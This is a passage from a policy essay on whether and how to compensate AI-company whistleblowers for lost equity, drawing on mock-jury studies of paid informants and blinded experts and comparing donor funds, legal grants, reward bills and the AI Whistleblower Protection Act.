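Shaw based the trial on the case of Thomas Goldstein, whom a California jury convicted of murder after an informant lied about the benefits he was receiving. A court overturned the conviction more than two decades later. Most participants watched a seven-minute video of an actor playing the informant, who was facing a 20-year sentence. They also rated whether he had testified because of his character or to improve his situation, on a scale from 0 (entirely his character) to 100 (entirely his situation).

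| What the informant said he would get | Voted to convict | Average rating of his motives (0 = character, 100 = situation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 55 |
| No promise, but he hoped for leniency | 40% | 71 |
| 1 year off his sentence | 43% | 67 |
| 10 years off his sentence | 35% | 77 |
| No informant testified | 27% | – |

An informant who expected nothing raised the conviction rate by 23 percentage points compared with no informant. One who would get a year off their sentence raised it by 16 points, and one who would get ten years off raised it by 8. The large reward therefore seems to have removed about two thirds of the informant's influence.

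Shaw could not rule out chance for the difference between the one-year and ten-year rewards. The experiment had 175 people in each of these groups and would have needed about 560 to detect that difference reliably, so the result does not show that the size of the reward has no effect. In the experiments on expert witnesses, jurors did react to how much the expert charged.

Among jurors who heard the informant say he would get nothing in return, 58% still named the hope of a lighter sentence as one of his two most likely reasons for testifying, and about 80% thought he was at least somewhat likely to get one. An AI whistleblower who truthfully denies being paid might face similar suspicion, particularly if listeners know that donors have helped other whistleblowers.

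However, people can think a witness is testifying for personal gain and still believe the testimony. Among jurors who heard the informant and voted to convict, 63% thought he was testifying to get a shorter sentence.

### What else jurors notice

Jurors may pay more attention to flaws in a witness's account than to his reasons for giving it. Shaw describes an experiment by DeLoach and others in which 384 students listened to a recording of a trial. In every version, the informant received five years off his sentence. Evidence that he had come forward only after hearing about this reward had no significant effect on verdicts. But when a lawyer exposed inconsistencies in his account, the conviction rate fell from 39% to 24%. When the lawyer showed how he could have learned a secret detail of the crime from someone else, the rate fell from 37% to 27%.

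An AI company trying to discredit a critic might therefore gain more from pointing out a contradiction in the critic's account than from showing that a donor paid the critic. The contradiction would also be more relevant to whether the warning was true.

Robertson and Winkelman tested whether jurors care about the conditions attached to a reward. A witness in a bribery case received immunity from prosecution either in return for helpful testimony or before she had said what she knew. The conviction rate was 44% in the first case and 50% in the second, which was not a significant difference, and 25% when she did not testify. Shaw objects that jurors may have seen both arrangements as favours from the prosecution. Listeners may likewise see little difference between a donor who promises to repay an AI employee before hearing their warning and one who buys the warning.

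Discussion may help people notice weaknesses in paid testimony. In *The Influence of Jailhouse Informant Testimony on Jury Deliberation*, Golding, Neuschatz and colleagues (2022) had 291 students deliberate in juries of five or six. Students who first voted guilty were more likely than the others to change their minds. But the informant was the main topic of discussion, whichever verdict the jury reached. Public debate about a compensated AI whistleblower could similarly focus on the whistleblower rather than the danger.

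### Character and circumstances

Neuschatz and colleagues suggested that jurors overlooked rewards because of the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain what people do by their character more than by their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. They tended to think that people who wrote pro-Castro essays really supported him, even when they knew that a coin toss had decided which side each writer took.

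Jurors who make this error might think that an informant came forward because he was a good person and give too little weight to what he would gain. In the second of the 2008 experiments, 76% of jurors explained the informant's decision only by his character, and they were no less likely to do so when he received a reward. If people judged AI whistleblowers the same way, compensation would do little harm to the whistleblowers' image, because listeners would attribute their warnings to courage or conscience rather than to the money.

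Other results fit this explanation less well. When Maeder and Pica told jurors about a reward, 78% pointed to the informant's circumstances, compared with 30% when there was no reward. Of the jurors who mentioned only his character, 90% voted to convict, compared with 18% of those who mentioned only his circumstances. Jurors' views of his motives may have determined their verdicts, or jurors who had already decided the defendant was guilty may then have described the informant more kindly.

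Shaw also doubts that researchers measured the error properly. They asked jurors to explain the informant's decision in their own words and sorted the answers into categories. They counted answers such as "he wanted to help" as statements about character, although these could equally describe a response to the murder of three children.

Surveys suggest that people care about rewards when asked directly. In one that Shaw cites, only 18% of students and 14% of online participants agreed that incentives do not affect the accuracy of informants' claims, and about 80% thought that jurors should know about the incentives. A donor who kept payments secret would be hiding something most people say they want to know, and discovery of the secret might do more damage than the payment would have.

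### Experts who do not know who is paying

A fee gives an expert a reason to favour whoever pays it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and the rest into thinking they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than the defence group did.

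*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested a remedy called blinding, in which an intermediary chooses an expert and pays for a review of the case without revealing which side requested it. The expert still earns a fee but doesn't know which conclusion would please the client.

In the experiment, 275 people watched a video of a staged medical negligence trial with a medical expert on each side. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Jurors thought blinded experts were significantly more credible. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. Starting from 46%, that would mean about 63% finding negligence if the patient's expert was blinded, and about 30% if the doctor's was. Blinding also changed the damages jurors awarded by more than $100,000.

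Jurors in this experiment were therefore willing to believe someone who had earned money from the case, as long as the money could not easily have influenced the conclusion. However, NSF reported that a neutral, court-appointed expert did not automatically persuade jurors more than experts hired by either side.

Blinding also seems to help some speakers more than others. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) found that blinded experts gained credibility when civil juries deliberated, although the facts of the case and jurors' own values still mattered a great deal. In a criminal trial, a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution. This is a reason for caution about assuming that blinding would help AI whistleblowers, who make accusations as prosecutors do.

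An AI employee can't be blind in the same way. A fund might promise to repay lost equity without asking what the employee plans to say, but the employee knows that praising the company would not have cost them the equity. The promise could reassure listeners that donors had not chosen the employee's words, but listeners could still suspect that donors wanted criticism of some kind.

### Would people distinguish repayment from profit?

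*Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters* (2025) uses three studies to argue that whether people see a whistleblower as a hero or a traitor depends on the motives they attribute to the whistleblower. Compensation could therefore change how the public sees a whistleblower even if it did not change the whistleblower's actual motives.

No experiment appears to have tested whether listeners believe an unproven warning less when the whistleblower's losses have been repaid, or whether they react differently when the whistleblower makes a profit. In Butler and his colleagues' laboratory game, members of the public approved of paid whistleblowers but already knew the reports were true. In the jury experiments, participants had to decide whether to believe paid witnesses, but those witnesses had not given anything up.

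If listeners care mainly about whether a whistleblower was paid, repaying half of the whistleblower's lost equity might hurt that person's image as much as a generous reward would. In the worked example, a rational listener had no reason to doubt a warning when donors repaid only half. Real listeners might doubt it anyway, and the whistleblower would then lose half the equity without getting full credit for the sacrifice.

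Listeners might also react more favourably than the jury experiments suggest. A shorter sentence leaves an informant better off, but listeners who learn that donors repaid half of a researcher's lost equity can see that the researcher still made a sacrifice. Their reaction may depend largely on whether they hear about the loss and the payment together.

An experiment could settle some of this by giving four groups of people the same warning but telling each group that the researcher had received a different amount, either nothing, half the loss, all of it or twice as much. It would need several hundred people in each group to detect an effect as small as the one Shaw found.

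### Regulators

Regulators are probably less influenced than the public by whether a whistleblower is paid, because they can demand documents and often employ people who understand technical claims. *The Inside Track* (2024), a report on financial rewards for whistleblowers, advises authorities to "prioritise the message, not the messenger". The American agencies that run reward programmes already take this approach, since they pay whistleblowers themselves.

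Experienced investigators can still misjudge reports. In the workplace game that Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider ran in Hamburg, people playing prosecutors investigated fewer reports when whistleblowers had protection, even under rules that kept most reports true. A busy official might similarly use compensation as an excuse to set aside a difficult warning.

### Journalists

Journalists have to decide whether to believe a whistleblower and how to describe them. A sacrifice gives readers a simple reason to pay attention. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, press reports gave the rough value of his equity. A compensated whistleblower's story would be more complicated and harder to fit into a headline. The opinion writer's complaint about "a nation of paid informants" could cover both someone who had made millions and someone who had only got their own money back.

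None of these experiments tested how journalists react to paid sources. When a source brings documents, journalists can check those instead of relying on the source's motives, as Vox's reporting on OpenAI's incorporation papers showed. A forecast gives them much less to check, and they would have more reason to tell readers who had paid the forecaster.

### Colleagues

Colleagues can usually judge a technical warning better than outsiders can, and can better estimate what the whistleblower has given up. They may also have known the whistleblower for years. The findings about expert witnesses therefore suggest that colleagues should rely less than outsiders on payment when judging whether the warning is sound.

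A whistleblower's colleagues have more reason than outsiders to see the warning as a betrayal. Petty et al. excluded students who belonged to either of the groups competing for scholarships, so their results describe how outsiders react to apparent disloyalty. People inside the group would probably react more strongly, especially if the warning threatened the value of their own shares. A colleague who lost money because of the warning might resent learning that donors had repaid the whistleblower's losses. This resentment could make it harder for the whistleblower to find work or to get people to confirm the story, even if they privately thought it was true.

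### The public

The public is the most likely to rely on clues about a whistleblower's motives, because few people can assess a technical claim about AI and most will never see the documents. They may also have heard only one or two facts about the whistleblower. In Kokotajlo's case, one was often that he had risked about 85% of his family's wealth.

Giving up one financial interest can draw attention to others, such as the OpenAI equity that Jacob Coxon still held when he left Anthropic. Compensation would give sceptics another interest to point to, even if the whistleblower were still worse off overall.

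People's opinion of the accused may matter as much as their opinion of the accuser. In the study by Golding and colleagues, the informant's testimony led to more guilty verdicts by changing how jurors saw the defendant. People who already distrust an AI company may readily accept a paid critic's account, while people who admire the company may dismiss that account over even a small payment.

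## How could compensation be designed to keep warnings credible?

A $1 million payment from a donor to replace a whistleblower's lost equity attracts different people than a $1 million payment from a government fine, and gives listeners different reasons for doubt. Anyone designing a payment has to decide who provides it, how much it covers, when it arrives and what the recipient must do to get it. Donors, charities and legislators have each suggested answers for AI whistleblowers.

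### What people have proposed

In response to OpenAI's exit papers, the blogger Nathan Young suggested that funders reimburse whistleblowers for half of what they lose. Young thought many people would hesitate to give up $500,000 or more that they were counting on for retirement, a house or their children's schooling. Young also proposed an annual integrity prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone in AI who had made a personal sacrifice to stick to their principles.

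Some whistleblowers can already get help with their expenses. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that support AI insiders. LASST pays for lawyers and court proceedings in cases about AI safety. The other two, Psst.org and The Signals Network, can also pay for therapy, security, living expenses during a case and help with changing careers. Lost equity is not listed among the costs that any of them covers.

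The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would ban retaliation against current and former staff and contractors who report certain AI dangers or breaches of federal law. It would not pay anyone for the report itself. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress usually offers such awards only when it sets broad standards for an industry, which it had not done for AI.

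Beri and Baker want rewards for AI whistleblowers at the SEC's rate of 10% to 30% of the sanction, or higher. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which focuses on advanced AI chips, would pay the SEC's rate to people who report illegal exports. The version reproduced by congress.wiki (2026) passed the Senate without objection on 20 May 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as held at the desk, waiting for the House to act. A House committee had approved a bill of the same name 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us.

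| Proposal | Who pays | How much | When | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young's matching offer | Donors | Half of the loss | After the loss | The person lost money by speaking out |
| Young's integrity prize | Donors | About $100,000 a year | After judges have checked the winner's record | The person bore a cost for their integrity |
| Legal defence grants | Charities | Legal costs, sometimes other expenses | Before or after the expense arises | The charity accepts the case |
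| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The employer | Double back pay with interest, plus damages | After a successful complaint or lawsuit | The employer retaliated against a protected report |
| Beri and Baker's reward | The government | 10–30% of a sanction, or more | After the sanction | The tip led to the sanction |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | The government | 10–30% of the fine collected | After the fine | The information led to the fine |

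### Paying for the freedom to speak

A fund could promise to repay anyone who loses equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, whether they later praise the company or predict disaster. Donors could not favour the critics they agreed with, so payment would depend little on what the person concluded, as when an expert witness is not told which side hired them.

The promise would also make silence more reassuring, because fewer people would keep quiet to protect their equity. But it could be expensive, because the fund would also pay people who never gave a warning. If 500 people leaving OpenAI had each held $1.7 million of equity, repaying all of them would have cost $850 million. An offer to repay half would probably have cost much less than half that, since people with nothing to say would have signed and kept everything.

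The arrangement works only when people lose equity by refusing a contract. If a company dismisses someone after a warning, the fund has to decide whether the warning was the cause. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her concerns were unrelated to the dismissal and gave another reason, which she disputes. Unlike a court, a private fund could not order both sides to produce evidence in such a case, so it would risk either compensating people dismissed for unrelated reasons or turning away people who had suffered retaliation.

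A reward pays someone for making an accusation. Under the chip bill, the Commerce Secretary would base each award on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, and a bigger fine would allow a bigger award. That suits smuggling cases, where the government wants evidence of a specific crime and can check it before paying. The bill would also require informants to submit their information under penalty of perjury. But if a fund paid for AI warnings based on their usefulness, employees would have a reason to present an ambiguous test result as proof of danger.

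Legal defence grants fall between these two approaches. The organisations that award them can accept or reject any case, which helps them avoid bad claims but may lead applicants to stress whatever they think the funder cares about. The temptation to do so should be fairly weak, because the money pays for a lawyer or a therapist and leaves the applicant no profit.

### How much of the loss to repay

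Young wanted whistleblowers to lose some money, but not a huge amount, and saw willingness to give up half as a costly signal of integrity. The worked example supports this, since repaying half of the equity brought forward ten more people with real concerns and no one without them. A 50% match would have given Kokotajlo about $850,000 and left his family with a little over 57% of its wealth, so he would still have made a very large sacrifice.

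Young also argued that this would be good value. Young guessed that foundations concerned with AI safety might pay $1 million to $10 million to place one person of integrity inside OpenAI, and a whistleblower already has inside knowledge. Covering half of Kokotajlo's equity would have cost less than the low end of that range. Half of the $11 million that the average seller received in OpenAI's 2025 tender offer would fall within it.

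Compensating everyone for the same percentage of their lost equity could leave some whistleblowers with too small a loss to make their warnings credible and others with a larger loss than necessary. At a 50% rate, someone with $200,000 of equity would lose only $100,000, which might not deter a person with a grudge. Someone with $11 million would still lose $5.5 million, probably far more than it takes to show sincerity.

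A fund could instead leave the first part of each loss uncovered, like an insurance deductible, and repay the rest. In the worked example, nobody without a real concern would give up $1 million to speak, and speaking already did $500,000 of harm to a person's career. Leaving the first $500,000 of lost equity uncovered would therefore deter everyone without a real concern, provided they held at least that much equity.

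Covering everything above a $500,000 deductible would cost $10.5 million for the person with $11 million of equity, almost twice as much as covering half. Donors would also have to guess the right deductible, because they don't know how much an insincere person would pay to speak. A loss of $500,000 means little to someone who has already sold millions of dollars of shares. The fund could base the deductible on each person's total wealth, but then applicants would have to reveal their finances to strangers.

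Legal defence grants leave most of a whistleblower's sacrifice in place. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. Even $200,000 is less than an eighth of $1.7 million, so a grant can ease the fear of legal bills without giving listeners much reason to doubt a whistleblower who has also lost equity.

An award set as a share of the sanction may bear little relation to what the whistleblower lost. To cover a loss of $1.7 million, a 30% award would require a sanction of about $5.7 million, and a 10% award would require $17 million. Beri and Baker suggest higher percentages for AI unless sanctions are large, because staff may be giving up lucrative careers. They would always keep the award below the sanction, since otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, have the company pay the penalty and the employee collect a larger award, and split the difference.

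### Before or after the warning

A donor can repay a whistleblower afterwards without weakening the original warning, if the whistleblower didn't expect it. But the next person to leave will have heard about the payment, so donors can surprise people only a few times. If staff in the worked example thought that donors fully repay half of all whistleblowers, those who care only about their average outcome would treat this like a guarantee of half their losses, and all 25 warnings would still be real. If donors kept paying and staff came to think the chance of repayment was 90%, there would be 33 real warnings and 48 unfounded ones.

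People also differ in how much they will rely on a payment that may never come. A parent with a mortgage might disregard it, while a colleague who enjoys taking risks might count on it. Donors who want to reach cautious people therefore have to promise compensation in advance, and the promise is less likely to damage a whistleblower's credibility if it covers only part of their losses.

Young's prize would be uncertain by design. Judges who had shown integrity would vote each year, and investigators would look into the winner's record. Young wanted them to be at least 90% confident that they would still endorse the award in ten years. Because the prize would be uncertain and equal to about 6% of what Kokotajlo risked, it would barely reduce the sacrifice a listener saw and would persuade few people to speak out for the money. It might do more for the winner's reputation, since future employers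 would know that careful judges had examined the case.

Late payments don't help someone who has just lost a salary. All three defence organisations can pay expenses in advance. Donors could also lend whistleblowers money to live on until they find work. A loan on ordinary terms would prevent hardship, but the whistleblower would still bear the loss. Listeners would therefore have little new reason to doubt the warning, as long as the donors really expected repayment.

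### Who pays, and who knows

If compensation comes from a group campaigning to halt AI development, a company can easily portray the whistleblower as a paid campaigner. It can make a similar argument if the donor owns shares in a rival. A court that makes the employer pay is harder to attack as partisan, and its judgment is also evidence that the company retaliated. A public fund may look neutral too, although less so if the government is in a dispute with the company.

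The chip bill would put fines from cases that depended on whistleblowers into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would pay for awards and investigations of reports, and any surplus would go to the Treasury. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) stresses that the programme needs no new public money. But once all outstanding awards were paid, the agency could spend some of the fines on its own enforcement, and critics might say that this gave it a reason to impose fines.

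Congress could finance an indemnity fund for AI staff with a levy on every large AI company. The fund could not rely on fines, because many warnings concern legal conduct. A levy would also make it harder to accuse whistleblowers of serving a hostile donor, because the money would come from the companies.

Listeners can take a payment into account only if they know its terms, whoever pays. A useful disclosure might be that a researcher lost $2 million of equity, that a named fund repaid $1 million under rules it had published before she resigned, and that nobody at the fund had seen her warning. Listeners would then know what she had given up and that she had expected the payment when she decided to speak.

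Full disclosure is not always possible. Some exit agreements forbid people to discuss their terms, and anonymous sources cannot publish financial records that could identify them. The fund could still publish its rules, its donors and the total it has paid, and the source could show the details to a journalist in confidence.

### Making the company bear the loss

A commenter in the LessWrong thread about Kokotajlo objected that donors who repay a clawback may be subsidising the contract that caused it. Supporters of compensation can reply that the company wanted silence more than the equity, and that the clause stops keeping staff silent once they know somebody will cover their loss.

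A fund could also require whistleblowers to hand over anything they later recover from the company, up to the amount the fund paid them, so that donors don't cover losses the company reverses. If donors had compensated Kokotajlo on those terms in early May 2024, he would have returned the money when OpenAI let him keep his equity.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would make the company pay compensation from the start. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes the Act and its House counterpart as still pending. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

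The bill does not mention equity. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might treat a clawback as retaliation, or dismiss the value of a private company's shares as speculative. To remove the doubt, they would add one sentence naming equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also want double back pay to include equity. They point to *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, where a California court held that stock options are not wages.

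Including equity would make a large difference to the amount of compensation. According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, engineers at Anthropic receive a median of about $557,000 a year, and 44% to 57% of that is equity. If an engineer earning the median received half of it in equity and was out of work for two years after retaliation, compensation for the lost pay would be about $1.1 million with equity and $557,000 without it.

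| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary and equity lost over two years | $1.11 million |
| Double back pay, counting salary only | $1.11 million |
| Double back pay, counting salary and equity | $2.23 million |

For this engineer, doubling only the salary would replace all of the lost pay, whereas doubling the equity too would turn the indemnity into a reward. Gitau and colleagues worry about remedies that cover only 20% to 30% of the harm. Double back pay on salary alone would cover so little only if the lost equity was worth about six to nine times the lost salary, which is possible for senior staff at a company whose value has risen sharply.

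Doubling can also make up for the risk of losing in court. An employee with a 50% chance of winning would, on average, recover what they had lost. One who was almost certain to win could expect to profit. But the court would award the money because the employer retaliated, and the amount would not depend on how alarming the original report was.

Some employees might still abuse the law. The bill requires only a reasonable belief in the danger, and Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Someone who expected to lose their job for poor work could make a report first, as employees in the Hamburg experiment seem to have done. An employer could respond by producing criticism of the person's work written before the report.

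The bill would do less for people like Kokotajlo, who criticised OpenAI in public. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and superiors, but does not mention warnings to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public warning if official channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

They would also ban companies from imposing agreements that discourage protected reports, even agreements the companies never enforce. The SEC already has such a rule for reports about securities violations, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for retaliating against an AI whistleblower. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million, enough to make donors' subsidies much less of a concern.

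### Would a ban on clawbacks remove the sacrifice?

A ban on clawbacks lets critics keep their vested equity, so speaking out no longer shows that they are willing to lose it. In the worked example, a ban would lead to 35 real warnings and 80 unfounded ones, the same as full repayment. The objection that full repayment makes warnings less credible therefore applies equally to a ban.

A ban has some advantages over a payment. The whistleblower receives no money from a donor that opponents could point to. A ban also protects people who would never have heard of a fund. Like full repayment, it need not weaken warnings if other losses, such as unvested equity and career damage, are enough to deter insincere critics.

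People who keep their equity can also choose to make a sacrifice by selling shares and giving some of the proceeds to a charity unconnected with AI. This might be a better signal than a clawback, because people could give more when they were more alarmed, as senders do in the models of burned money. Selling the rest of their shares would also remove any suspicion that they were protecting an investment.

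Staff of a private company can sell their shares only when the company lets them. If former employees had a legal right to sell or donate vested shares, critics could do so to show their sincerity, and others would not have to pay for the right to speak.

### What is private equity worth?

A fund that aims to repay half of a whistleblower's loss may repay far more or less than that if it values the lost equity at the last tender offer price. Suppose the equity is worth $2 million at that price and the fund pays $1 million. That payment would cover the whole loss if the shares later halved in value, but only a sixth of it if they tripled.

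Donors could wait until former colleagues were next able to sell their shares, then pay half of what the whistleblower's shares would have sold for. In the same example, they would pay $500,000 if the price halved and $3 million if it tripled. The whistleblower would always lose half, and would have no financial reason to want the company to fail. A listener might find that reassuring, because a whistleblower whose warning lowered the share price would receive less. But donors wouldn't know in advance how much they would owe, so they would probably need to set a maximum.

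Waiting also delays payment, perhaps for years if the company holds no sale. The fund could pay a small part immediately and settle the rest later. Courts face the same difficulty when they award damages for private shares. Sayidali and colleagues call it strange to leave such a central question to years of litigation.

### Experts instead of sacrifice

Experts can sometimes tell whether a sincere whistleblower is right or mistaken, which the whistleblower's sacrifice doesn't show. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets AI insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. Beri and Baker suggest that a government office could similarly advise people on whether they have reasonable grounds for a report.

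Expert review could make warnings much more credible when combined with partial repayment. In the version of the worked example with eight sincerely mistaken staff, repaying half of the equity produced 25 real warnings and five mistaken ones. Suppose reviewers endorse four in five of the real warnings and one in five of the mistaken ones. They would endorse 20 real warnings and one mistaken one, so 95% of the endorsed warnings would be real, compared with 83% of all warnings. The reviewers would also reject five real warnings, so they should not be able to stop anyone from speaking.

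With full repayment, the same reviewers would receive 35 real warnings and 83 unfounded ones. They would endorse 28 of the real warnings and about 17 of the unfounded ones, so only 63% of the endorsed warnings would be real. Expert review can therefore replace part of the sacrifice, but the reviewers would have to be far more accurate to replace all of it.

An expert who sees only an anonymous description can say whether it would be alarming if true, but verifying it requires access to the company. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal law, would require large AI developers to hire licensed auditors twice a year and give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A federal official could also order extra audits to check compliance with the law. An auditor with those powers could find out whether a company had skipped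 a safety test, and the finding would not depend on the whistleblower's finances.

If auditors looked into an employee's concern during a routine visit, the employee would also have the deniability that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommended, so there would be less retaliation to compensate for.

A weakness of the draft, however, is that each developer would hire its own auditor. Forensic experts tended to favour whichever side they believed had hired them, and auditors who want repeat business may do the same. To limit this, the draft would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry and to report their funding sources. The government could go further by choosing the auditor whenever a whistleblower has raised a concern.

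### Reporting in confidence to a competent agency

An employee who reports confidentially to an agency may avoid retaliation and so have no losses to compensate. The public also doesn't have to judge the employee's motives, because the agency reports what its own investigators found. The EU's AI Office already has a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues call the first in the world to specialise in AI.

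The chip bill shows how such a system might work. Informants could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but the Commerce Secretary could require a name before paying an award. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. It would then update the informant at least every 90 days, leaving out anything that might harm the investigation.

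An agency that receives whistleblower reports could tolerate many false ones if it rarely acted on them. Beri and Baker point out that companies respond to the chance that a false report will succeed, not to the number that arrive. If false reports often led to punishment, companies would have less reason to obey the rules, since they might be punished anyway. The agency therefore needs enough skilled staff to check reports. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year.

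Psst.org offers a private alternative called The Safe, which matches workers who have similar concerns so that they can come forward together. This should help honest people who are afraid to be the only accuser. Pei and Strulovici warned that people may make false accusations if a system removes all of their risk, so someone still needs to check the workers' claims. Two employees could also share a mistaken view of a test result.

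The chip bill would split an award equally among people who submit a joint report, which gives an informant a reason to leave colleagues out. An indemnity would not have this problem, because each person would claim for their own loss. The bill also excludes many compliance and audit staff from awards, with exceptions such as for those who reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier. Excluding people whose job is to find problems may make sense for a reward, but it would make much less sense for an indemnity, since safety researchers who find a danger can lose as much equity as anyone else.

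Under confidential reporting, the public has to trust the agency instead of the whistleblower. That trust may be misplaced if the agency lacks technical staff or depends on the company for information, or if the government has political reasons to ignore the danger. Agencies also have trouble with forecasts, because officials can establish that a test result is genuine and a researcher's reasoning is competent but still disagree about whether disaster will follow. They could publish the range of their estimates, which would be better evidence of the danger than the size of the researcher's lost equity.
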